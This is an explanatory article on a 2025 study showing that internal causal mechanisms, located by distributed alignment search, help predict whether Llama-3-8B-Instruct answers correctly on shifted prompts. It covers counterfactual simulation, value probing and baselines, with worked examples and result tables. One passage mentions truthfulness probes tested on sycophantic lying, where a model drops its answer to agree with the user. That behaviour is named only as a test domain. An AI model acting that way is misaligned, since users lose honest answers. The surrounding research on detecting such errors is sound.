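# Using internal causal mechanisms to predict when a language model will answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs

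## Predicting correct answers and locating causal variables

Correctness prediction means estimating whether a model's output is right without knowing the right answer. It matters for language models because nobody can test them on every input they will receive. The number of possible inputs multiplies with each added word, and people in a new setting will phrase things in ways the testers never tried. Developers would like some warning when a model is used outside the conditions in which it proved reliable.

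Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, can sometimes describe the steps by which a model solves a task that it does well. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Huang, Tao and colleagues at Stanford tested whether knowing those steps helps predict when the model will get the task wrong on changed inputs. They concluded that it does. They proposed two predictors that rely on this knowledge, counterfactual simulation and value probing, and compared them with older predictors on five tasks.

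### Scoring a predictor

Researchers run the model on questions with known answers and label each output 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A predictor uses the question and the model's run, but never the label, to score each output. Outputs that are more likely to be right should get higher scores. Most predictors need some labelled examples first. Huang and colleagues call these the verified set and draw them only from in-distribution inputs, which are the kind of inputs they use to fit the predictor.

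The usual measure of success is AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Take five answers:

| Answer | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right |
| B | 0.8 | right |
| C | 0.6 | wrong |
| D | 0.5 | right |
| E | 0.2 | wrong |

Answers A, B and D are right, and C and E are wrong, so there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The predictor ranks A and B above both C and E, which makes four pairs in the correct order. It ranks D above E but below C, which adds one more. The AUC-ROC is the fraction of pairs in the correct order, here five out of six, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means that the predictor tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

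AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores. It would be the same if A's score dropped from 0.9 to 0.61, so it does not measure whether a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of being right. A predictor with a good AUC-ROC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a model answers 96% of questions correctly, and a predictor catches 80% of its errors while wrongly flagging 10% of its correct answers. Among 1,000 answers, the predictor will flag 32 errors and 96 correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which do not reveal this problem.

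### Confidence scores

The traditional predictor uses the model's own output probabilities. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In a perfectly calibrated model, 70 in 100 of the answers with probability 0.7 would be right. Even that would not guarantee a useful ranking: a model that gave every answer 0.7 and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, and its probabilities would not help at all to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A confidence score averages the logarithms of the token probabilities over a chosen set S of output tokens:

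f = (1/|S|) Σ log cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the probability of the i-th token in S. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 score (−0.105 − 0.916)/2 ≈ −0.51, the same as two tokens at 0.6 each. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a long answer from scoring low just because of its length.

Researchers have to choose S, either by taking the first n tokens or by picking out answer tokens such as "yes" or "no". Taking the first n tokens requires no knowledge of what an answer looks like, but in a chatty reply most of them may have nothing to do with the answer. Picking out answer tokens works only if one knows what to look for. For a free-form task about prices, Huang and colleagues tried both methods, using the first 98 tokens, a length they chose on development data, and every capitalisation of "yes" and "no".

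The other choice is the temperature T, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the probabilities. With a large vocabulary, changing T can reverse the ranking of two answers, so it can affect even a measure that depends only on order. This can't happen with just two possible tokens. Suppose answer A has a single rival token, two logits behind, while answer B has a hundred rivals, each seven logits behind. At T = 1, A gets a probability of 0.88 and B gets 0.92. At T = 2, A gets 0.73 and B only 0.25. Developers tune the temperature on familiar data, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which neural networks tuned this way were well calibrated only on familiar inputs.

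### Correctness probes

A network's internal state may hold evidence that its output probabilities lack. At every layer the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A correctness probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on these activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. For the activations x at a location L (a given layer and token), it computes

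φ(x) = σ(Wx + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

W holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to fit the outputs to the correctness labels. The verified set must therefore include both right and wrong answers, which is difficult to arrange when errors are rare.

This procedure does not favour activations that the model uses to solve the task. It can pick up any pattern that correlates with correctness in the training data, even if the correlation fails elsewhere. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives an example involving probes that separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, the same probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUC-ROC near 0, meaning they ranked almost every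 false statement above the true ones. A probe that had only learned which words tend to go together would behave this way, since "Paris is not in France" contains the same familiar pairing as "Paris is in France". The failure disappeared in later layers.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested correctness probes on ten datasets and four models. The probes read activations at the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With the open model Mistral-7b-instruct, they reached an AUC-ROC of 0.85 on trivia questions, against 0.75 for the best confidence score, and 0.92 against 0.71 on mathematics. When a probe was moved to a new dataset, its AUC-ROC usually stayed above 0.5 but rarely beat the best confidence score. Even these transfer results are generous, because the researchers also credited probes that ranked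 answers backwards. Transfer worked better between datasets that required similar skills, such as recalling facts, and they concluded that models carry many "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

More recent work has confirmed the failures and cast doubt on that explanation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the other four, but they scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a general signal does exist, but training on narrow data does not isolate it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026)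 reports a similar pattern for correctness probes. Those trained only on the question set TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, and joint training improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models tested.

Some probes do transfer to new datasets. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe moved between two mathematics datasets and still beat every baseline. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe in a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when it moved between datasets, while probes in Gemma and Qwen models lost all of theirs. It is hard to know beforehand whether a probe will transfer. Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from the geometry of two probes, but their method needs a probe already trained on the new domain, and therefore the labels that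 were missing in the first place.

### What counts as a changed input

Machine learning researchers usually call an input out of distribution if it differs from the model's training data. Huang and colleagues instead define the term relative to a task. They treat a task as a function from certain input variables to an answer, and count everything else in the prompt as background. In their price task, the model has to say whether an item's price is strictly between a lower and an upper bound, so the answer depends only on the price and the two bounds. Replacing the dollar signs with £ signs doesn't change this function, but the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

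They give two reasons for the definition. Outsiders often have no access to a model's training data, and even with access they could not say how far a prompt lies from it without knowing which features the model uses. This makes their sense of "out of distribution" somewhat unusual. Prices in pounds, for example, are presumably not rare in web text, but they are absent from the examples used to fit the predictor. Some of the shifts also change the values of the input variables as well as the background, for example by writing people's names in Chinese. Huang and colleagues deliberately picked changes that lowered accuracy, so their results cover only shifts that hurt the model.

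A model that solves a task by a systematic procedure should keep solving it on unfamiliar inputs as long as the task stays the same, which is the reason to look for that procedure.

### Interchange interventions

The theory behind the search is causal abstraction, an account of when a simple causal description is faithful to a complicated system. A neural network is itself a causal model, with neurons as variables and weights fixing how each one depends on earlier ones. A high-level causal model has far fewer parts. The simplest useful one is a chain of three variables:

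X → V → Y

X is the input, Y is the output, and V is a causal variable, an intermediate quantity that the network is supposed to compute on the way. The arrows represent the strong claim that X affects Y only through V. In the price task with the upper bound fixed at $10, X is the item's price together with the lower bound, V is whether the price exceeds the lower bound, and Y is yes or no.

An interchange intervention tests whether a particular part of the network carries V. The experimenter runs the model on a base input, an item at $3 with a lower bound of $5, for which V is false and the answer is no. The experimenter then runs it on a source input, an item at $8 with the same bounds, for which V is true. Next, the experimenter copies that part of the network's state from the source run into the base run and lets the base run continue. If that part carries V, the model should now answer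 yes, even though the price in its prompt is still $3.

This example is a weak test because yes is also the source's own answer, so copying the network's entire state would have passed. A better pair of inputs calls for an output that neither run would give alone. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates this with addition, where V is the carried one. The base input 17 + 25 carries a one and the source input 30 + 47 does not. Putting the source's value of V into the base run should change the output from 42 to 32, whereas copying the entire state would give 77.

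### Distributed alignment search

The next step is to find the part of the network that carries V. We could test neurons or groups of neurons in turn, but a single neuron often helps represent several things at once. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem with a network that has two inputs and two hidden units and returns true only if both inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit holds a mixture of the two. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) but replace the first hidden unit's value with its value from a run on (1, 1). If that unit represented the first input, the output should become true. It stays false, because the final sum is about −0.26 and must exceed zero for true. If we instead undo the rotation, swap in the first coordinate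 from the run on (1, 1), and rotate again, the sum is 0.08 and the output becomes true. The network represents the first input along a direction that combines both hidden units.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method they introduced, learns such directions by gradient descent. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, let r_base and r_src be the activations at one location in the base run and the source run. The intervention replaces r_base with

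r_inv = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_src

The rows of the matrix Q are the learned directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by QᵀQ keeps the part that lies along those directions, and multiplying by I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. So the formula takes V from the source and everything else from the base. For example, suppose the state has two activations, Q is the single direction (0.6, 0.8), r_base is (2, 1) and r_src is (5, 0). The component along Q is 2 for the base and 3 for the source. The intervention therefore moves the base one unit along Q, to (2.6, 1.8), which raises its component along Q to 3 and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. Huang and colleagues call what lies in that perpendicular part, which is everything in the state outside V, background variables.

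Each training example consists of a base input, a source input and a counterfactual label, y_cf. The high-level model supplies the label: work out V for the source, put it into the base, and read off Y. The loss is

ℓ = average of −y_cf · log y_inv

where y_inv is the network's output distribution on the base input after the swap. Since y_cf is 1 for the expected token and 0 for all others, the loss is small when the network gives the expected token a high probability. Training changes only Q; the network's own weights stay frozen. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs from the 1,024 × 1,024 combinations of inputs that the model had answered correctly. DAS therefore finds V as it appears when things go well.

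Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the network produces the output that the high-level model predicts. DAS consistently had the highest IIA among the methods that Mueller and colleagues compared in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. But Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that two non-linear extensions of DAS have since scored higher on most of the variables tried.

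### What a high IIA shows

A high IIA is causal evidence, which a probe cannot provide, because the experimenter changed these directions and the output changed as the high-level model predicted. A low IIA is harder to interpret. For the carried 1 in addition problems, DAS reached an IIA of only 65% at the best layer of Llama-3.1, and Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether Llama-3.1 lacks this variable or represents it in a form that a linear method misses.

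A perfect score also does not settle what the directions represent. Geiger and colleagues located a variable in the language model BERT that appeared to record whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 100%. Closer analysis showed that the variable split almost perfectly into two separate records of which words were present. The network had stored the words needed to determine the relation but had not yet computed it at that point. In a different network, a variable for whether two objects are equal did not split this way.

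A powerful enough search can also find structure that the network did not learn in training. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on an untrained network that performed at chance. DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when that layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Non-linear maps increase this risk. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), sufficiently complex maps reached near-perfect alignment even with networks that could not do the task. DAS's restriction to linear maps gives some protection, and testing on new pairs gives more.

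Huang and colleagues found that representations with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, until IIA came close to 1. Some representations in early layers had a strong causal effect but predicted correctness poorly on changed inputs. They suggest that the model computes these early quantities easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

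## How counterfactual simulation and value probing work

### The argument from mechanism to correctness

Both methods rest on the same argument. A model that keeps answering a kind of question correctly probably has a systematic way of solving it. Researchers can locate that solution by studying examples the model got right. If the model then answers a new question without using the solution, its answer is more likely to be wrong. On a poster about the work, Huang and colleagues put the last step in positive terms, saying that a model that uses the same mechanism on an unfamiliar example probably gets it right. A predictor needs both claims to hold, since it has to give low scores to wrong answers and high scores to right ones.

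Consistent success suggests that a model follows some procedure, but it may not be the intended one. In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, a model should continue "Grace and Peter were working at the school. Grace decided to give a ball to" with "Peter". According to the LessWrong essay *an introduction to language model interpretability*, the small language model GPT-2 roughly looks for a name that isn't repeated, which only approximates finding a plausible recipient. If the sentence also mentioned that Peter had lost his own ball, Peter would still be the obvious recipient, but both names would appear twice. Huang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by telling the model to output the non-repeated name, which makes finding that name the intended task.

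The premise is weaker for factual recall because the task is a look-up table, for example from cities to countries, and a model that has one entry right may lack another.

The next premise is that researchers can locate the solution. DAS finds directions that change the output as expected, but an intervention can do this through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can happen. Suppose a state has two activations. The first varies between inputs but has no effect on later layers. The second would affect later layers, but it is 0 on every input. If the base state is (1, 0) and the source state is (3, 0), copying the whole source state into the base run gives (3, 0), which changes nothing downstream. Copying only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (2, 1). The second activation is now 1, a value it had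 in neither run, and later layers respond to it.

This can happen in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an IOI experiment in which patching one such direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer raised it by 8%. Wu and colleagues have replied that such effects can still be meaningful. In correctness prediction, a test input might pass or fail because of activations that don't normally affect the model's answer.

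The last premise, that answers produced without the solution tend to be wrong, also has exceptions. A model may reach the right answer another way, such as by remembering the question. It may also run the usual procedure on a wrong value. A model that misreads $3 as $8 can clearly conclude that the price is above a $5 lower bound, and answer accordingly.

### Counterfactual simulation

Counterfactual simulation scores a test answer by inserting its causal variable V into other examples:

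1. Run the model on the test input, and record its answer and its activations along V's directions.
2. Pick k examples from the verified set that the model answered correctly.
3. Run each of these again with the test input's V in place of its own, leaving the background variables alone.
4. Compare each new output with the one the high-level causal model predicts, and average the agreement.

In IOI, V is the position of the name to output, either "first" or "second". Huang and colleagues mainly studied Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where they located V in layers 9 to 12, at the last token of the repeated name's second occurrence.

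This example uses invented names and scores. The test sentence is "Mei and Omar were working at the school. Mei decided to give a computer to", and the model answers "Omar". Omar is the second name, so V should be "second". One verified example mentions Grace and then Peter, with Peter repeated, so the model originally answered "Grace". With the test input's V inserted, the model should answer "Peter", which does not appear in the test sentence. If the model gives the second name in 9 of 10 verified examples after the swap, the test answer scores 0.9.

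For another test sentence, "Aisha and Bo were working at the park. Bo decided to give a kite to", the model wrongly answers "Bo". This again implies "second", but only 4 of the 10 verified examples give their second name after the intervention, so the answer scores 0.4. If half of the verified examples had "second" as their own position, 5 of the 10 would have agreed without it, and a score of 0.4 would mean that the inserted state did not push them towards "second".

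#### Why averaging works

The average estimates P(Y | V), the probability of the expected output given V alone. In the chain X → V → Y, V should settle the output by itself. In a real network the background variables, B, have some influence as well. Each verified example supplies one background, and averaging over many of them removes the dependence on any particular one:

P(Y | V) = Σ P(Y | V, B) P(B | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

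The sum runs over the possible backgrounds. In an ordinary run, V and B come from the same sentence and may be related. Here the experimenter takes V from the test input and B from examples chosen independently of V. This makes P(B | V) equal to P(B), so a plain average over random verified examples is enough to estimate the sum.

These backgrounds are all familiar, so the interventions test whether the V from an unusual prompt still works in them. They do not directly test whether the later layers could use that V in the unusual prompt itself.

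#### Where the expected answer comes from

The method doesn't need the correct answer to the test question, because the expected output can be derived from the model's own answer. In a simple chain, such as city to country to output, the expected output is the model's answer itself. If the model answers "Mali" for the test city, its V should make the model output "Mali" on the verified examples too. In IOI, the experimenter first converts the model's answer into a position, then uses the name in that position in each verified example as the expected output.

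Huang and colleagues also allow the experimenter to infer the position from the test sentence. This would reveal when a model had computed the wrong position, but working out the position of the non-repeated name already solves the task.

When the expected output comes from the model's own answer, the score measures whether V and the answer agree. The main possibilities are:

| What happened in the test run | Answer | Score |
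|---|---|---|
| V has the right value and the answer follows it | right | high |
| V has the right value but later layers fail to use it | wrong | low |
| V is garbled and the model guesses badly | wrong | low |
| V is garbled but the model finds another route | right | low |
| V has the wrong value and the answer follows it | wrong | high |

The last two rows are mistakes by the predictor. The procedure does not rule them out, so the method works only if they are uncommon. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) make a similar point about interventions in general, cautioning that a subspace can control a decision without indicating whether the decision is right. They adapted both methods to predict whether a model judges computer programs correctly.

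#### Two ways to measure agreement

The simpler version uses the probabilities of the first n output tokens:

f = (1/kn) Σᵢ Σₜ −y_cf,t · log y_inv,t

The sums run over the k verified examples and the n tokens. As in DAS training, y_cf marks the expected token and y_inv is the model's output distribution after the swap. The formula is a cross-entropy, so lower values mean better agreement. An expected token with probability 0.9 contributes 0.11, and one with probability 0.2 contributes 1.61. A correctness score should instead be higher when agreement is better, so the formula as printed in the May 2025 preprint would rank well-supported answers last and turn an AUC-ROC of 0.9 into 0.1. The results make sense only if the researchers reversed the sign before ranking. Campos and colleagues avoid the issue by averaging the probability of the expected answer over 16 verified examples, so that higher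 is better.

The equation for P(Y | V) averages probabilities, and averaging their logarithms also gives a different result. Suppose that for one test input, the expected token has probability 0.99 with one verified example and 0.01 with another, while for a second test input it has probability 0.5 with both. The average probability is 0.5 for both inputs, but the cross-entropies are 2.31 and 0.69. The logarithmic version heavily penalises a V that fails completely in even a few backgrounds.

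The other version, output mapping, translates each output into a meaningful value, such as a name or "yes", and counts matches:

f = (1/k) Σᵢ [τ_out(y_cf) = τ_out(y_inv)]

The bracket is 1 if the two values match and 0 otherwise, and τ_out is the translation rule. The IOI scores of 0.9 and 0.4 were computed this way. Output mapping ignores differences in wording that don't affect the answer, which helps with free-form replies, but someone has to know what an answer looks like and write rules to extract it.

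### Two variables in the price task

The price task needs only one causal variable when the upper bound is fixed. When both bounds vary, it needs two: P, whether the price is above the lower bound, and Q, whether it is below the upper bound. The answer is yes only if both are true. Huang and colleagues check one variable at a time and treat the other as background.

A verified example in which both P and Q are true is more useful than one in which Q is false. If Q is false, the answer will be "no" whatever P is, so inserting the test input's P cannot change it. If both are true, the answer after the swap will be "yes" if P was true in the test run and "no" if it was false. The same test works for Q, so when the model answers "no" to the test input, the swaps can show which check failed, which the answer alone does not reveal.

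The model did not seem to follow this two-variable description completely. Huang and colleagues observed what looked like a shortcut, where the model may answer no without checking the upper bound if the price fails the lower-bound check. They located P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12, which fits this order.

Suppose the bounds are $5 and $10 and the item costs $3. In the high-level model, P is false and Q is true, since $3 is below $10. But a network that takes the shortcut never computes Q, so inserting whatever is stored where Q would be could make a correct "no" look unreliable. Only the P check is meaningful in this case. A high-level model can give the right answer for every input and still include steps that the network sometimes skips.

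### Value probing

Running k extra examples for every test answer is expensive. Value probing instead reads V directly from the test run. Researchers train a linear classifier τ on the activations along V's directions, using verified examples that the model answered correctly. Unlike a correctness probe, it learns to tell the values of V apart, such as "first" and "second". The training loss is

ℓ = average of −1(v̄) · log τ(x)

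where x is the activations, v̄ is the value of V in that example, and 1(v̄) is 1 for that value and 0 for the others. The score for a test answer is the probability of the most likely value:

f = max τ(x)ᵢ

As an invented example with two values, let z be the activation along a single direction. In the verified set, "first" examples have z near −2 and "second" examples have z near 2. The classifier gives "second" a probability of σ(2z), where σ is the same function as in a correctness probe. A test input with z = 1.5 gets 0.95 for "second" and one with z = −1.5 gets 0.95 for "first", so both score 0.95. An input with z = 0.1 scores only 0.55, which marks its answer as doubtful. Campos and colleagues use the distance of the probability from one half, which produces the same ranking when there are two values.

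The value probing score does not depend on the model's answer. If V clearly indicates "first" but a later layer fails and the model gives the second name, the score is still high. Counterfactual simulation can catch that error because it compares V with the answer.

Huang and colleagues propose that a score can be low because the state lies close to a boundary between values or because it lies outside the region that all the values occupy. The first explanation is true by construction. The second is doubtful for a linear classifier, which usually becomes more certain as a state moves away from the boundary. In the example, a state at z = 20 is ten times as far out as any normal "second" example, yet its score is almost exactly 1. With more than two values, a distant state gets a low score only if it happens to lie where the leading values are nearly tied. Value probing can therefore give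 its highest scores to some of the strangest inputs, which is a drawback because the method is meant for unfamiliar inputs. Measuring the distance to the verified examples would detect these cases, which the maximum probability misses.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in the data they need and in what they cost to run. In this comparison, which follows the one by Huang and colleagues, N is the number of output tokens and k is the number of verified examples used for each test answer:

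| Method | Wrong examples for fitting | Counterfactual pairs | Generating output | Forward passes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | no | no | yes | N |
| Correctness probe | yes | no | sometimes | 0.5 to N |
| Counterfactual simulation | no | yes | yes | N × k |
| Value probing | no | only to locate V | sometimes | 0.5 to N |

A classifier that reads a middle layer needs only half a forward pass because the later layers don't have to run. Counterfactual simulation takes by far the most compute. With the 98 output tokens used for the price task and 10 verified examples, one score would take 980 forward passes. Huang and colleagues did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because they lacked the computing power. It takes much less compute when the answer is a single token, and Campos and colleagues needed only 16 extra passes per program. Locating V is a separate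 step that is done only once, and it took them several GPU hours per layer.

Fitting requires no wrong examples, which is an advantage, but choosing the layer and the number of directions may require them. Huang and colleagues made these choices on validation data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They centred their interventions on the layer with the highest AUC-ROC, which requires wrong answers to compute. Developers with no known errors could choose the layer by IIA instead, but a high IIA does not guarantee good predictions.

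### Linearity and prior knowledge

Value probing works only if V's states lie in a linear subspace and flat boundaries can separate its values. If "first" examples had z near −3 or 3 and "second" examples had z near 0, no single cut-off could separate them. Counterfactual simulation relies on DAS, which searches only for linear subspaces, but it does not need flat boundaries between values.

Both methods also require prior knowledge of the task, because researchers have to propose the high-level causal model before they can look for its variables. Huang and colleagues used causal models that earlier researchers had proposed and tested, and they expect automated tools to reduce the need for this prior knowledge. Such a tool might describe what a set of directions represents, and researchers could turn the description into a chain from input to concept to output. They would check the chain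 with interchange interventions before using it to score answers.

Huang and colleagues also argue that partial knowledge of how a model answers is enough. Their example is MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Nobody fully understands how a model answers these questions, but it has to represent the position of the option it chooses, and that position can serve as V. They suggest that medical records could offer similar structure if models wrote them with symbolic references to source data.

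Partial knowledge of a model's process can help only with errors that disturb the part it describes. If new option labels disrupt the model's processing, its position variable may become unclear and the score should fall. But after a mistake in the algebra, the model may strongly favor the wrong option and still represent that option's position clearly. Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of incomplete causal model is probably why their methods did not beat confidence scores on MMLU's familiar questions.

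## How the methods compared with confidence scores and ordinary probes

### Five tasks with two shifts each

Huang and colleagues did nearly all their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model that is small and weak by late-2026 standards. They gave it five tasks. Earlier researchers had identified the main steps models use to solve two of them, IOI and the price task (PriceTag), but had only partly explained how models solve the other three. The last column shows how many directions DAS used for each causal variable.

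| Task | What the model has to do | Causal variable | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | output the name that isn't repeated | position of that name | 256 |
| PriceTag | say whether a price lies between two bounds | whether the price passes each bound | 1 |
| RAVEL | name the country a city is in | the country | 1,024 |
| MMLU | answer a multiple-choice question | position of the chosen option | 4 |
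| UnlearnHP | avoid identifying a Harry Potter passage | whether to refuse | 4 |

In UnlearnHP, the system prompt tells the model to pretend it knows nothing about the Harry Potter books. A user then shows it a passage and asks which book it comes from. The output counts as correct if it does not mention the books or their author, so the task measures whether the model follows an instruction, not what it knows. The researchers kept only passages the model could identify without that instruction.

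Each task has a standard prompt and two altered ones. For IOI, one altered prompt replaces common American names with the names of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese, and the other turns the sentence into a short story followed by a question. For PriceTag, one changes the currency sign, and the other is carelessly written, with "b/t" for "between" and stray punctuation. RAVEL's standard prompt gives one city with its country and then asks about another city. One altered version labels the entries in Japanese, and the other gives two example cities from the same country.

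On MMLU, they either replaced the option labels A to D with radio-alphabet words (Alfa, Bravo and so on), or dropped every question whose answer was A and added a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A". For UnlearnHP, they either lengthened the passage from between 10 and 64 words to 128, or reworded the request so that the reply had to start with "Book:".

The story version of IOI arguably changes the task. The model has to work out which character probably receives the object, while in the standard prompt it has to give the name that isn't repeated. The answer is the same in these sentences, but a model could reasonably reach it by different steps in each version. This shift also caused the largest fall in accuracy, from 98% to 71%.

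For each task, Huang and colleagues drew three random samples and divided each into 2,048 examples for training, 1,024 for validation and 1,024 for testing (half as many for UnlearnHP). Each part had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They used only familiar inputs to choose settings such as the layer, so the altered prompts were new to every predictor.

### Familiar inputs

On familiar inputs, confidence scores and ordinary probes were often as good as the new methods. Counterfactual simulation had an AUC-ROC of 0.999 on IOI, against 0.935 for the best confidence score, and 0.908 on RAVEL, against 0.895 for an ordinary correctness probe at the last prompt token. But that probe did better on PriceTag (0.955 against 0.907) and UnlearnHP (0.940 against 0.919), and a confidence score did better on MMLU (0.810 against 0.785).

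With output mapping, counterfactual simulation averaged 0.904 across the five tasks and the last-token probe averaged 0.883. The first-token version of counterfactual simulation averaged 0.845.

The last-token probe had the advantage of training on many labelled errors. Because the model answers 98% of IOI prompts correctly, collecting the 1,024 wrong answers in a single training set takes about 51,000 prompts.

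Confidence scores did worst where the model could answer freely. On PriceTag, the confidence score computed from "yes" and "no" tokens predicted correctness no better than guessing (0.498). Huang and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the lack of a principled way to assign an exact probability to an event in free-form text, since a model can express the same verdict in many ways.

### Changed inputs

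Counterfactual simulation's advantage appeared mainly on the altered prompts. In the table, "confidence" is the score from the first output tokens at temperature 1. "Best baseline" is the highest result on that shift among all the confidence scores and two kinds of correctness probe that ignore the causal variable. One kind of probe uses the last token, and the other uses background variables. The asterisks mark a single average for counterfactual simulation over the last three shifts.

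| Shift | Accuracy (%) | Confidence | Last-token probe | Best baseline | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency sign | 96 → 91 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 98 → 83 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.767 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, Japanese labels | 90 → 86 | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.908 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, examples from one country | 90 → 72 | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
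| MMLU, misleading fifth option | 65 → 55 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.770 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passage | 97 → 96 | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.931 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded request | 97 → 92 | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.739 | 0.649 | 0.772 |
| PriceTag, typos | 96 → 80 | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.82* |
| IOI, story version | 98 → 71 | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.749 | 0.805 | 0.82* |
| MMLU, new option labels | 65 → 60 | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.82* |
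| Average | | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.798 | 0.745 | 0.862 |

Counterfactual simulation had the highest score on eight of the ten shifts. The most striking case was the shift to Chinese names, which cut the model's accuracy by 15 points and lowered the last-token probe's score from 0.822 to 0.607. Counterfactual simulation still ranked nearly every right answer above every wrong one.

It clearly did worse on the longer Harry Potter passages than the confidence score computed from answer tokens, which reached 0.931. There would have been little reason to choose that score in advance, since it reached only 0.664 on familiar UnlearnHP prompts. It also fell to 0.491 when the researchers reworded the request.

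The better temperature also changed with the inputs. On familiar MMLU questions, a temperature of 1 worked slightly better than 2. A temperature of 2 was better with the new option labels (0.761 against 0.707) but much worse with the misleading fifth option (0.679 against 0.770).

### What the reported gain measures

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% "over prior baselines", but they don't specify which baselines. The figure matches the gap between the averages for counterfactual simulation (0.862) and first-token confidence at temperature 1 (0.723). That gap is in percentage points, and the relative improvement would be about 19%.

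First-token confidence is a simple baseline, and counterfactual simulation's lead depends a good deal on which baseline it is compared with. The lead is only 6.4 points over the best baseline on each shift. That comparison is too harsh, because a developer can't know beforehand which baseline will do best on unlabelled inputs. A more realistic comparison uses the baseline that did best on familiar inputs for each task, which is the last-token probe for PriceTag, RAVEL and UnlearnHP, and first-token confidence for IOI and MMLU. Those baselines average 0.751 on the altered prompts, about 11 points below counterfactual simulation.

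Some of the gain comes from knowing how to extract the answer from the model's output. The first-token version of counterfactual simulation averaged 0.810 on the ten shifts. With the new currency sign, it scored 0.624, about the same as confidence, while output mapping scored 0.856. Answer extraction doesn't explain the whole advantage, though, because confidence scores restricted to answer tokens did no better on average than those from the first tokens.

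### Value probing did less well

Huang and colleagues say in their abstract that both of their methods score highly on familiar inputs and, on unfamiliar inputs, beat methods that ignore causal structure. The results support this for counterfactual simulation, but only weakly for value probing. Value probing scored 0.603 on familiar RAVEL prompts, well behind every other method, and averaged 0.773 over the five familiar tasks, below first-token confidence at 0.803.

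Value probing averaged 0.745 on the altered prompts, slightly above first-token confidence and the last-token probe. It beat every baseline on only four of the ten shifts, once by 0.004. Its lead over the last-token probe depends entirely on the story version of IOI, where that probe scored 0.444. Without this shift, the last-token probe would average 0.744 and value probing 0.739.

One reason may be that value probing ignores the model's answer. This could explain its result on the Chinese names, where it scored 0.611 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 with the same causal variable. On RAVEL, another reason may be that the classifier has to learn boundaries between all 158 possible values of the variable, one for each country in the dataset.

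Huang and colleagues also trained an ordinary correctness probe on the causal variable. It averaged 0.781 over the ten shifts, higher than value probing's average. This probe learns directly from right and wrong answers, so it can use any difference between them within the variable, including those unrelated to how clear the value is. Comparing it with the last-token probe isolates the effect of where the probe is applied. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the causal variable is itself at the last token, and the two probes' scores never differed by more than 0.002 on the altered prompts. On the six shifts of the other three tasks, the probe on the causal variable averaged 0.809 and the last-token probe 0.697.

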